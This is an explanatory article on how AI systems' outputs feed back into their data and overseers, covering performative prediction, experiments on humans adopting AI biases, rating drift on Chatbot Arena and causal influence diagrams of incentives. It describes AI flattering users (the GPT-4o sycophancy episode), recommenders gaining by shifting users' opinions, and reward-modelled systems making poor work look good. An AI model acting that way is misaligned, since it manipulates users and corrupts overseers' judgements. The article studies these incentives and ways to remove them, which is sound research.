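# Modelling an AI system's feedback effects on its environment and its human overseers

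## What are the feedback effects of an AI system?

An AI system's outputs, such as a forecast, a ranking, a paragraph of text or a command to another program, affect the world around it. A feedback effect is a change that the system causes in its surroundings and that later alters its own inputs, training or instructions. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street makes the street busy, and the extra traffic then appears in the next batch of traffic data.

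Some people in an AI system's environment have power over the system. They rate its answers, correct it, give it instructions, retrain it or switch it off. Anyone with this power is an overseer, including an ordinary user if the developer trains the system on that user's ratings. When the system and an overseer change each other, the influence is reciprocal.

### The one-way picture

The simplest model of an AI system runs in one direction, from an input to the system's output to that output's effect. Suppose an assistant picks five news stories for one person each morning, summarises them, and asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each. Once a month, the developer retrains the assistant on these ratings. In the one-way model, the inputs are the day's news and the user's interests, the output is the five summaries, and the effect is that the user is better or worse informed. This model is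 enough to check whether the summaries are accurate.

An AI system's effects can come back to influence the system itself. Suppose an assistant summarises the news for a user each morning. The user clicks on some links, repeats a story to a colleague, comes to care more about one scandal than they did last week, and rates the summaries in that frame of mind. Those ratings shape next month's assistant, which is therefore partly a product of last month's assistant. A description that stops when the user finishes reading leaves out this return influence.

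Control engineers call a system an open loop if its outputs don't affect its later inputs, and a closed loop if they do. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply these terms to machine learning in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory of machine learning assumes an open loop, in which the data come from a process that no model's predictions can affect. This assumption is harmless for a program that classifies galaxies.

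### How effects return

Effects can reach the news assistant again by several routes, and a fix for one often does nothing for another.

The quickest feedback effect occurs when an AI system changes the state of the world during a task in a way that affects its later steps. Suppose a user asks for a briefing on an election, and the assistant opens articles on a newspaper's site that allows five free ones a month. When it tries to open a sixth, it hits a paywall. The assistant's earlier actions caused this, although nobody's mind has changed and no training has taken place. A programmer who tests each step separately will never see the problem.

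Effects also return through later inputs. The user's reading history, which the assistant consults, covers only stories the assistant chose to show. Pagan and colleagues note that the time a person spends on an item depends on what the recommender offered, which creates a feedback loop even if the person's interests never change. Effects can also return through other people: the user repeats a summary, friends post it, and the assistant finds the posts and counts them as new confirmation. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates this process. In each of three rounds, the simulation adds one report derived from the model's own output and one to three simulated people who repeat it without new evidence. More of them repeat it when the model is more confident. Training the models to give less weight to inherited reports cut average drift and error by 65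 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. The simulated people follow a formula, so the simulation demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often real people contribute to it.

Effects return to the system more slowly through its training data. The user can rate only the stories that the assistant picked, so the data used for retraining lack the ratings the user would have given the rest. Lenders have the same problem, since they find out whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. Pagan and colleagues give a test for this route: if the same data would have arrived whatever the system decided, there is no loop through the training data, however often the developer retrains. Language models can affect later training data in more than one way. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list model outputs that end up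 in the public text on which later models train, and human annotators who hand their labelling work to another AI.

A real case similar to the news assistant occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows users' feedback changing the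 model, which is half of a feedback loop, but it doesn't establish that the model had first changed what those users liked.

The other half of the feedback runs through the overseer's own beliefs and standards. After a year of short, confident summaries, a user may come to sincerely judge a careful, hedged one to be bad work and rate it lower. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift, in which a system's actions alter the values by which people later judge it. More ratings would help with gaps in the training data but not with this shift, because every new rating applies the new standard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents also erodes the attention and skill that supervision needs, and that training on the resulting approvals may reinforce the decline.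 Theirs is a position paper that describes a potential loop, and how far overseers do change is an empirical question. A rating button is also a limited form of supervision, and *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that learning loops, though real, do not exist to provide oversight.

An overseer's expectations of how the system will behave are a fifth route. A user who expects the system's answers to be slanted reads and rates them differently. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) found that on a task with objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered people's trust whether or not the system improved.

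Engineers call a feedback loop reinforcing if it amplifies a disturbance and balancing if it dampens it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested than the other in a certain video. In one version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained; the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and the data from its own recommendations gradually removed the error. People can also react in ways that prevent the predicted outcome, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such loops self-negating.

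There is less evidence from real platforms than these simulations might suggest. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (*Human-AI coevolution*, 2025) observe that the available data usually record users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

### Where the idea comes from

Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, was founded on the idea that control is a loop. Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby shaped the field. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener defined feedback as "controlling a system by reinserting into it the results of its past performance". In simple engineering feedback, the results serve only as numbers for correcting the next movement, as when a hand closes on a cup. Wiener thought the process could be called learning if the results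 can change the general method of performance. One of his examples was a telephone service that the Philips company ran in the Netherlands, which kept a record of past calls and gave better service to the numbers a subscriber rang most.

Researchers still use cybernetic models for the human side. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risks against their goals, decide, and intervene, for example by retraining the system. A thermostat works in much the same way, comparing a room's temperature with a setting. The news assistant complicates this loop because, unlike a room, it can change the setting, which here is its overseers' goals.

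Economists came to the problem through forecasting. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome it predicted, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. Suppose that a forecast delay of $f$ minutes on a road leads enough drivers to avoid it that the actual delay is $30 - f$. A forecast of 20 produces a delay of 10 and a forecast of 0 produces a delay of 30, but a forecast of 15 comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the general result that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. However, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs cases in which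 predictions match the outcomes they bring about but explain none of the variation among them. Machine learning researchers took up the subject only around 2020, under the name performative prediction.

### The tools

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the assistant's graph, one arrow runs from the user's taste on Monday to Monday's selection, and another from Monday's selection to the user's taste on Tuesday.

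A structural causal model adds the arithmetic. It has one equation for each variable, stating how that variable's direct causes and chance produce it. Let $t_1$ be the user's taste for political news on Monday, from 0 to 1, and let $a_1$ be 1 if the assistant leads with politics and 0 if it does not. A possible equation for Tuesday is

$$t_2 = 0.9\,t_1 + 0.1\,a_1 + u,$$

where $u$ stands for chance and averages zero. Pagan and colleagues used a similar blend of old opinion and new content in their simulation.

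An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the equation that produces it, from outside, to see what else changes. Interventions matter because observation alone can give a badly wrong estimate of a system's effect. Suppose half of users have a taste for politics of 0.8 and half 0.2, and the assistant leads with politics only for the first half. On Tuesday the two halves average 0.82 and 0.18, and an analyst who only compares them might attribute the whole gap of 0.64 to the assistant. If we intervene so that the assistant leads with politics for everyone, the average is 0.55, and if it leads with politics for no one, the average is 0.45, so its effect is 0.10. The first intervention is usually written $do(a_1 = 1)$, and the same notation applies to statements. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses $do(F)$ for publishing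 a forecast $F$ and examines whether the distribution of the outcome depends on it.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes, such as "lead with politics if the user clicked on politics yesterday". Reward is a number that scores what the system did. In OpenAI's description of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the training process scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward is therefore part of the training procedure, and it can have its effect whether or not the system wants it.

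A Markov decision process can model feedback effects step by step. It consists of states, actions, transitions (the probability of each next state, given only the current state and action) and rewards. In a small example, the user is either a local-news reader or a politics reader, the assistant shows one story a day, and each thumbs-up gives a reward of 1. A local-news reader gives a thumbs-up to local stories with probability 0.6 and to political stories with probability 0.4, while a politics reader gives a thumbs-up to political stories with probability 0.9. Each political story shown to a local-news reader has a 0.1 probability of turning them into a politics reader, and a politics reader never changes back.

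If the user starts as a local-news reader, a local story is the better choice for a single day, with an average of 0.6 approvals against 0.4 for politics. Over thirty days, showing local news every day gets 18 approvals on average, while showing politics every day gets about 22. Politics has the higher total from the twelfth day. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts, and in this example it alone determines whether changing the user brings more approvals.

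### Effect, reward and aim

People who worry about feedback effects and people who dismiss the worry often confuse three claims. The first is that a system has an effect, such as the assistant's stories making people more political. The second is that training rewards the system for that effect. The third is that the system aims at it.

In the example above, a political story changes the user by the same amount whether the horizon is one day or thirty, but the system gains from the change only over the longer horizon. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that a system receives in training. The system may never act on the incentive, because it had too little data or its training stopped at a mediocre policy. An effect can also appear without any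 incentive to produce it. For example, an assistant that learned to write by imitating human headlines may have picked up their manipulative tricks.

Aim is the hardest of these to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on some objective, and they make no claim about minds or moral status. Under one causal definition they discuss, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intended an action if it took the action, had an alternative, and could expect no better result from any alternative, given its own world model and utilities. This definition is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody can directly inspect its world model. The GPT-4o episode provides good evidence of an effect, and OpenAI itself judged that user ratings probably rewarded that effect, but the episode provides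 no evidence that the model was planning to please anyone.

Anyone modelling an AI system's feedback effects has to decide how to represent them, because causal loops fit badly into an ordinary causal graph. They also have to decide whether to model influence in both directions, or whether the influence back on the system is weak or slow enough to leave out. A third question is whether a learned system would behave the same way if its effects were different, given that its policy comes from training on the consequences of its outputs or on data about them. A falling rock would fall the same way whatever its effects on the people below, but this may not be true of an assistant that last month's readers helped to train.

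## Do AI systems change the people who judge them?

Overseers and an AI system influence each other only if the system also changes the overseers, and researchers have begun to measure whether it does. In experiments, they control which AI people interact with and compare those people's later judgements, so they can attribute a difference to the AI. Other evidence comes from records of people rating the same unchanged systems for months. These records cover far more judgements, but they show only a trend, and its cause is debatable.

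### One turn of a loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, in which the researchers built a feedback loop in stages. They first showed 50 people arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad".

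Noise in the training answers explains the jump. When a network can't reliably predict people's individual answers, it matches more of them by giving the more common answer more often. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as sad. Training on the participants' own answers, which were right 63% of the time, gave a result between these two.

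A new group of 50 people then worked alongside the biased network. Beforehand, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in about a third of disagreements. Their first answers also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the network.

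The same procedure produced no such effect when people replaced the network. People who studied the first group's answers were about as biased as that group, and the people who then saw this second group's answers stayed close to where they had started (51.5% against 50.6%). Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. The bias still grew when participants believed the network was a person, and when they believed other people's answers came from an AI, but less than when they knew they were working with an AI. The network's influence therefore came partly from its answers and partly from people's beliefs about AI.

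This kind of influence can also help. In another task, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were heading to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7, while working with an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. Overseers may therefore misjudge how a system has changed them.

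These experiments show causation. In one that used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, Glickman and Sharot showed people its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which were of white men. Afterwards, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. But nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers, so the experiments didn't complete the feedback loop. Participants were also judging faces and dots, not the AI, and the researchers don't know how long the bias lasts.

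Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed 53 people for two weeks. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift the rating. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. Some of this change might have happened without the chatbot, because it argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but their control conversations can't confirm this because those ratings began near the middle of the scale. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, which most assistants are not.

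### Verdicts on the AI itself

An AI system can raise its own scores without lastingly changing the people who judge it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some of the workers saw tags suggested by a language model. Five workers tagged each excerpt. When they saw no suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 picked. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

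Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 using the workers' tags as the correct answers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right tags and avoiding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the tags of unaided workers and 0.79 against the tags of workers who had seen its suggestions. This is experimental evidence that a system's output can influence the labels used to judge it, although it comes from crowdworkers on a subjective task. A modeller can represent this influence as an arrow from the system's output to the person's label, without a variable for a lasting change in the person.

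People's expectations also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models and to a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Before using the model, people given an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those given a deflated one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work with the model depended on which model they used, and the description made no detectable difference. The experiment took one session, so it can't show how long a false expectation lasts in daily use.

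Ratings are also unstable when nobody is trying to influence them. In one experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that their stated preferences had been swapped for others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. When one person's verdict changes, it is therefore only weak evidence that their standard has changed.

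### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of overseers' standards, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. On this public website, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The study used votes on pairs of frozen models, meaning dated releases and published models whose versions did not change.

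They model a verdict with a threshold. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and accepts an answer only if it reaches the threshold $r$. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose the answers have qualities 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 votes for the first, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, though the two voters agree about which is better. The absolute verdict depends on the threshold, while the comparison can stay the same.

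Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair of models at different times. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 points a month). In 2023 that share fell by up to 9 points, but the site then had few votes and a small set of early models.

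Something other than the voters might have changed, and Chen and colleagues tested several candidates:

- **Harder prompts.** The rise was 1.57 points a month after they controlled for the prompts' language, length and difficulty, and 1.30 on easy English prompts alone.
- **Changes in how companies ran the models.** A company can alter a frozen model's hidden instructions, which would often change the length of its answers. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, the rise was 1.16 points a month.
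- **Changes to the website.** The rise continued between redesigns, and the jumps at major redesigns were no larger than those at arbitrary dates.
- **A different crowd.** The same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when judging the same pair again. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people.

Newcomers were harsher too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". These voters had no recorded history on the site, so they probably arrived with higher standards. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI against all the AI they have encountered, so an unchanged model looks worse as other models improve. Models on the site improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the end of that period would score about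 78% against an average one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

This explanation fits the votes, but the study shows only a trend. Nobody measured which other AI systems the voters had used, and the average quality of models on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could also explain the trend. Voters may have raised their threshold for a good answer, or they may have started noticing more flaws in the same answer, and the votes would look the same either way. The votes end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising.

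The closest experimental evidence concerns how people judge other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal matters with an assigned AI for three weeks, as part of a randomised study of 1,364 people. Those given a flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those given a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the AI making people feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. The effect is small but causal, and it shows that talking with one partner can lower how people rate their conversations with others.

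Morabito and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their participants gave higher ratings when they expected more. The results may differ because their participants expected a particular model to be good and rated it higher for that reason, whereas Arena's voters didn't know which models they were judging. If so, a developer's advertising could raise ratings of its own product while other developers' progress lowers them.

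### Subtracting the drift

If a shift in standards affects all models equally, an evaluator can measure it on some models and subtract it from the results for the others. Suppose rejections of one frozen model's answers rise by 7 points over four months, while rejections on frozen pairs without that model rise by 6. Subtracting the 6 leaves 1 point to explain. A real fault in that model would remain after the subtraction, because it would not affect the other pairs.

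Chen and colleagues tried this re-anchoring on eighteen frozen models, seventeen of which had appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in standards using only pairs that did not include it. After they subtracted that shift, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method doesn't require knowing why standards moved, but it can't identify the cause either, because it would also remove the effect of prompts that got harder for every model. A developer should not always want the correction, because if users now need more from an assistant, their current dissatisfaction is worth knowing. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

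Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, applied the same logic to experts. They asked 63 researchers to score six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. They then fitted an automatic evaluator to these scores and used it to choose six AI ideas from the same pool for a second round, usually about three weeks later. The second round included the same human-written idea as a control.

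The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, which looks like a modest success for the evaluator. But the control idea had gained 0.44 points. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the control from the change in the thing under test:

$$0.29 - 0.44 = -0.15.$$

Zhang and colleagues made the subtraction for each researcher separately and got an average of −0.156, so the apparent gain had vanished.

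The estimate is much less certain than the study's title suggests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so it includes improvements larger than the original 0.29. The control's rise was not statistically significant either, and a single researcher's score for it would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. The subtraction also assumes that scores for the AI ideas would have drifted as the control's did. Familiarity might make that assumption false, since every researcher saw the control twice but fewer than half of the AI ideas were repeats. Arena's correction uses a far larger set of reference judgements.

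The study can't show that AI caused any drift, and the drift it suggests is towards leniency, the opposite of Arena's. Researchers did not significantly change the weight they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. As on Arena, the level of the scores was less stable than the reasoning behind them, though a sample of 63 people could have been too small to detect a moderate change in the weights.

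### A standard that moves

Users of the news assistant described earlier rate each summary on its own with a thumbs-up button, so if their standards change, the same summary might earn a thumbs-up one year and a thumbs-down the next. A developer who trains on both years' ratings then mixes two standards. Asking users which of two summaries is better would avoid much of this problem, but it wouldn't show whether either was good enough. It also wouldn't protect against a change in taste, such as a growing preference for confident summaries, which could change which summary users choose.

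A simple way to put a moving standard into a model is to let the threshold follow experience:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \lambda(\bar q_t - r_t) + u_t.$$

Here $\bar q_t$ is the average quality of all the AI answers a person saw in period $t$, $\lambda$ is how fast their standard adapts, and $u_t$ is random variation. If one system supplies a share $s$ of those answers, improving its quality by one point raises the person's next threshold by $\lambda s$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, that is 0.02 points for a system that supplies a tenth of the answers and 0.18 for one that supplies nine tenths.

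Only this part of the drift is a feedback effect of the system. The rest comes from competitors and would happen whatever the system did, so a modeller can treat it as an outside trend. A one-way model with a threshold that rises over time may be enough for a minor product, but if an assistant is nearly the only AI its overseers use, the model also needs to include the assistant's effect on the threshold.

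The Arena votes aren't enough to estimate $\lambda$. Voters who saw a stronger model in one comparison were not harsher in the next, which suggests that a single encounter has little effect. For a direct test, Chen and colleagues propose giving people stronger or weaker AI for matched tasks, having them all judge the same saved pairs of answers, and repeating the judgements after a delay.

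## How does a causal diagram show what an AI system gains by influencing people?

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out whether a system gains by changing the people who judge it. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some variables are the system's decisions and others are the utilities those decisions serve.

The diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, such as a user's opinion. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, and utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the system can observe the variable at the start of the arrow before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

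Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at maximising a given objective. They add an equation for every variable except the decision. The system's policy supplies the missing equation, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model whose variables one can intervene on.

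Suppose a recommender shows a user either neutral or extreme posts, and its utility is the number of clicks. In the simplest diagram, an arrow runs from posts to opinion and another from opinion to clicks. Extreme posts make the user extreme with probability 0.8, and neutral posts do so with probability 0.1. An extreme user clicks on a post with probability 0.9 and any other user with probability 0.5. The expected clicks per post are then

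$$\text{extreme posts: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82,$$
$$\text{neutral posts: } 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54.$$

Changing the user pays, although the objective mentions only clicks.

### Testing for an incentive

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy would change the system's utility.

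The formal definition compares two expected utilities. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable and $U$ the total utility, and let $\mathbf{pa}_D$ be what the system observes before choosing. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

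Here $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took that value while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. In the example, the optimal policy shows extreme posts, so the right-hand side is 0.82. If the user instead had the opinion that neutral posts would have produced, expected clicks would be 0.54, which is the left-hand side. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

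The definition excludes things that would help the system but that it can't affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but may have no move that causes this. Likewise, the recommender would get more clicks if users had arrived with extreme opinions, but no post can change those initial opinions.

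Side effects don't count either. If opinions made no difference to clicks, extreme posts would still make users more extreme, but the recommender would gain nothing from it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers a system's influence on a variable whether it is useful to the system or a side effect. Someone worried about polarisation needs the broader concept, because users are just as polarised in either case.

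A diagram with a single decision shows whether an instrumental control incentive is possible, without any numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a graph allows this incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. A directed path always follows the arrows forwards, as the path from posts through opinion to clicks does.

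The criterion is sound, which means that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the equations are. If no path runs from the decision to the variable, the decision can't change the variable, and if no path runs from the variable to the utility, changing the variable can't change the utility. In either case, the two sides of the definition are equal.

The criterion is also complete, meaning that whenever the path exists, at least one set of equations that fits the graph produces the incentive. Carey and colleagues show this by constructing such a set. In their example, the system chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Choosing 1 gives a utility of 1, but resetting the variable in question to the value it would have had under a choice of 0 reduces the utility to 0. Therefore, no rule based only on the graph could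 correctly rule out more cases.

Despite completeness, a particular system with such a path may not have the incentive. If extreme and moderate users both clicked with probability 0.5, a modeller could still draw the same graph, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing the user. A modeller can rule out the incentive from the graph alone if the path is missing, but otherwise needs to look at the numbers.

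### How the path differs between designs

Training methods can differ in where they put people between a system's output and its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the main proposals for safe advanced AI as diagrams so that readers can compare them.

In reward modelling, people give feedback on what the system does, and a second model learns from this feedback to score the system's later behaviour. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the system's action through the feedback to later rewards. The system can therefore gain by influencing the feedback, for example by making poor work look good.

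The 2019 diagram of reward modelling treats people's preferences as fixed. It has an arrow from the preferences to the feedback but none from the system's actions to the preferences. By the path criterion, the system has a possible incentive to influence what people report, but it has none to change what they prefer, solely because that second arrow is missing. If a year of short, confident summaries can change what users count as a good summary, the modeller has to add the arrow, which creates another path to reward through the users' preferences.

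In an assistance game, a person and a system share a reward that only the person knows. The diagram has an arrow directly from the person's preferences to the reward, so the system gains nothing by getting the person to judge it favourably. In debate, two systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces the person gets the reward, so the path from each system's arguments to its reward runs through the person's judgement. Each system can expose the other's misleading arguments, which should make the person harder to fool, but both still gain by influencing that judgement.

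*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to show a further problem with rewards that depend on people's evaluations. In its example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. The developers see temperature, rainfall and wind measurements but have no record of sunshine, so the diagram can't contain an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

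This training could produce an honest system, which reports what it believes, or one that predicts which answer the developers would judge true. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest system in practice.

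A question-answering system has no path through people to its reward if its answers can't affect the data used to score them, as with the galaxy classifier. A system that predicts the future may have such a path. Everitt and colleagues describe one that predicts a company's stock will be worthless within a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. In this self-fulfilling prophecy, the path runs from the answer to the state of the world and then to the reward.

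Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing this week if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing a forecast of survival leaves that chance unchanged, but publishing a forecast of failure frightens lenders and raises it to 95%. If a system gets a reward of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.90 for predicting survival and 0.95 for predicting failure, so it has an incentive to predict a bankruptcy that its own forecast would cause.

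A counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, removes this incentive by scoring each answer against what would have happened if nobody had read it. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does, and only the second has an arrow to the reward. In the example, a forecast of failure now gets an average reward of 0.10, and a forecast of survival gets 0.90. A developer can approximate this by keeping a random sample of answers secret and scoring the system only on those.

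The drawback is that the oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. In the earlier road example, a forecast delay of $f$ minutes produces an actual delay of $30 - f$. If the delay without a forecast is 30 minutes, the oracle forecasts 30, drivers avoid the road, and there is no delay. The published forecast is therefore wrong, even though the oracle has no incentive to manipulate drivers.

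### Rewarding only some of a system's effects

The counterfactual oracle ignores every effect of being read. A recommender's developer usually wants the system to ignore only the clicks that come from changing people's opinions, since clicks that come from showing people relevant posts are the point of the product. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding a system only for effects that travel along approved paths in the causal diagram.

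"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be delicate in this sense. A developer would struggle to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and might think it wrong to try. It is easier to remove any reward the recommender gets for changing them.

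To do so, the developer picks a default action and works out how the delicate variable would behave under it. Farquhar and colleagues call this the variable's natural distribution. Training then scores every action as if the delicate variable followed that distribution:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,],$$

where $a$ is the action under test, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that the delicate variable $Z$ would have taken under the default.

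If neutral posts are the default, 10% of users are extreme for scoring purposes, whichever posts the recommender shows. Extreme posts and neutral posts both score

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54.$$

The recommender no longer gains anything by making users extreme.

This removes the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions, but extreme posts still make 80% of users extreme, and the recommender may have another reason to show those posts. Suppose extreme posts have catchier headlines, which add 0.05 to the probability of a click whatever the user's opinion. Under the new objective, extreme posts score 0.59 and neutral posts 0.54, so the recommender shows extreme posts and most users become extreme. If neutral posts have the catchier headlines instead, the scores are reversed and the recommender shows neutral posts. The new objective therefore protects users' opinions only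 if the system's other incentives happen to favour actions that don't change them.

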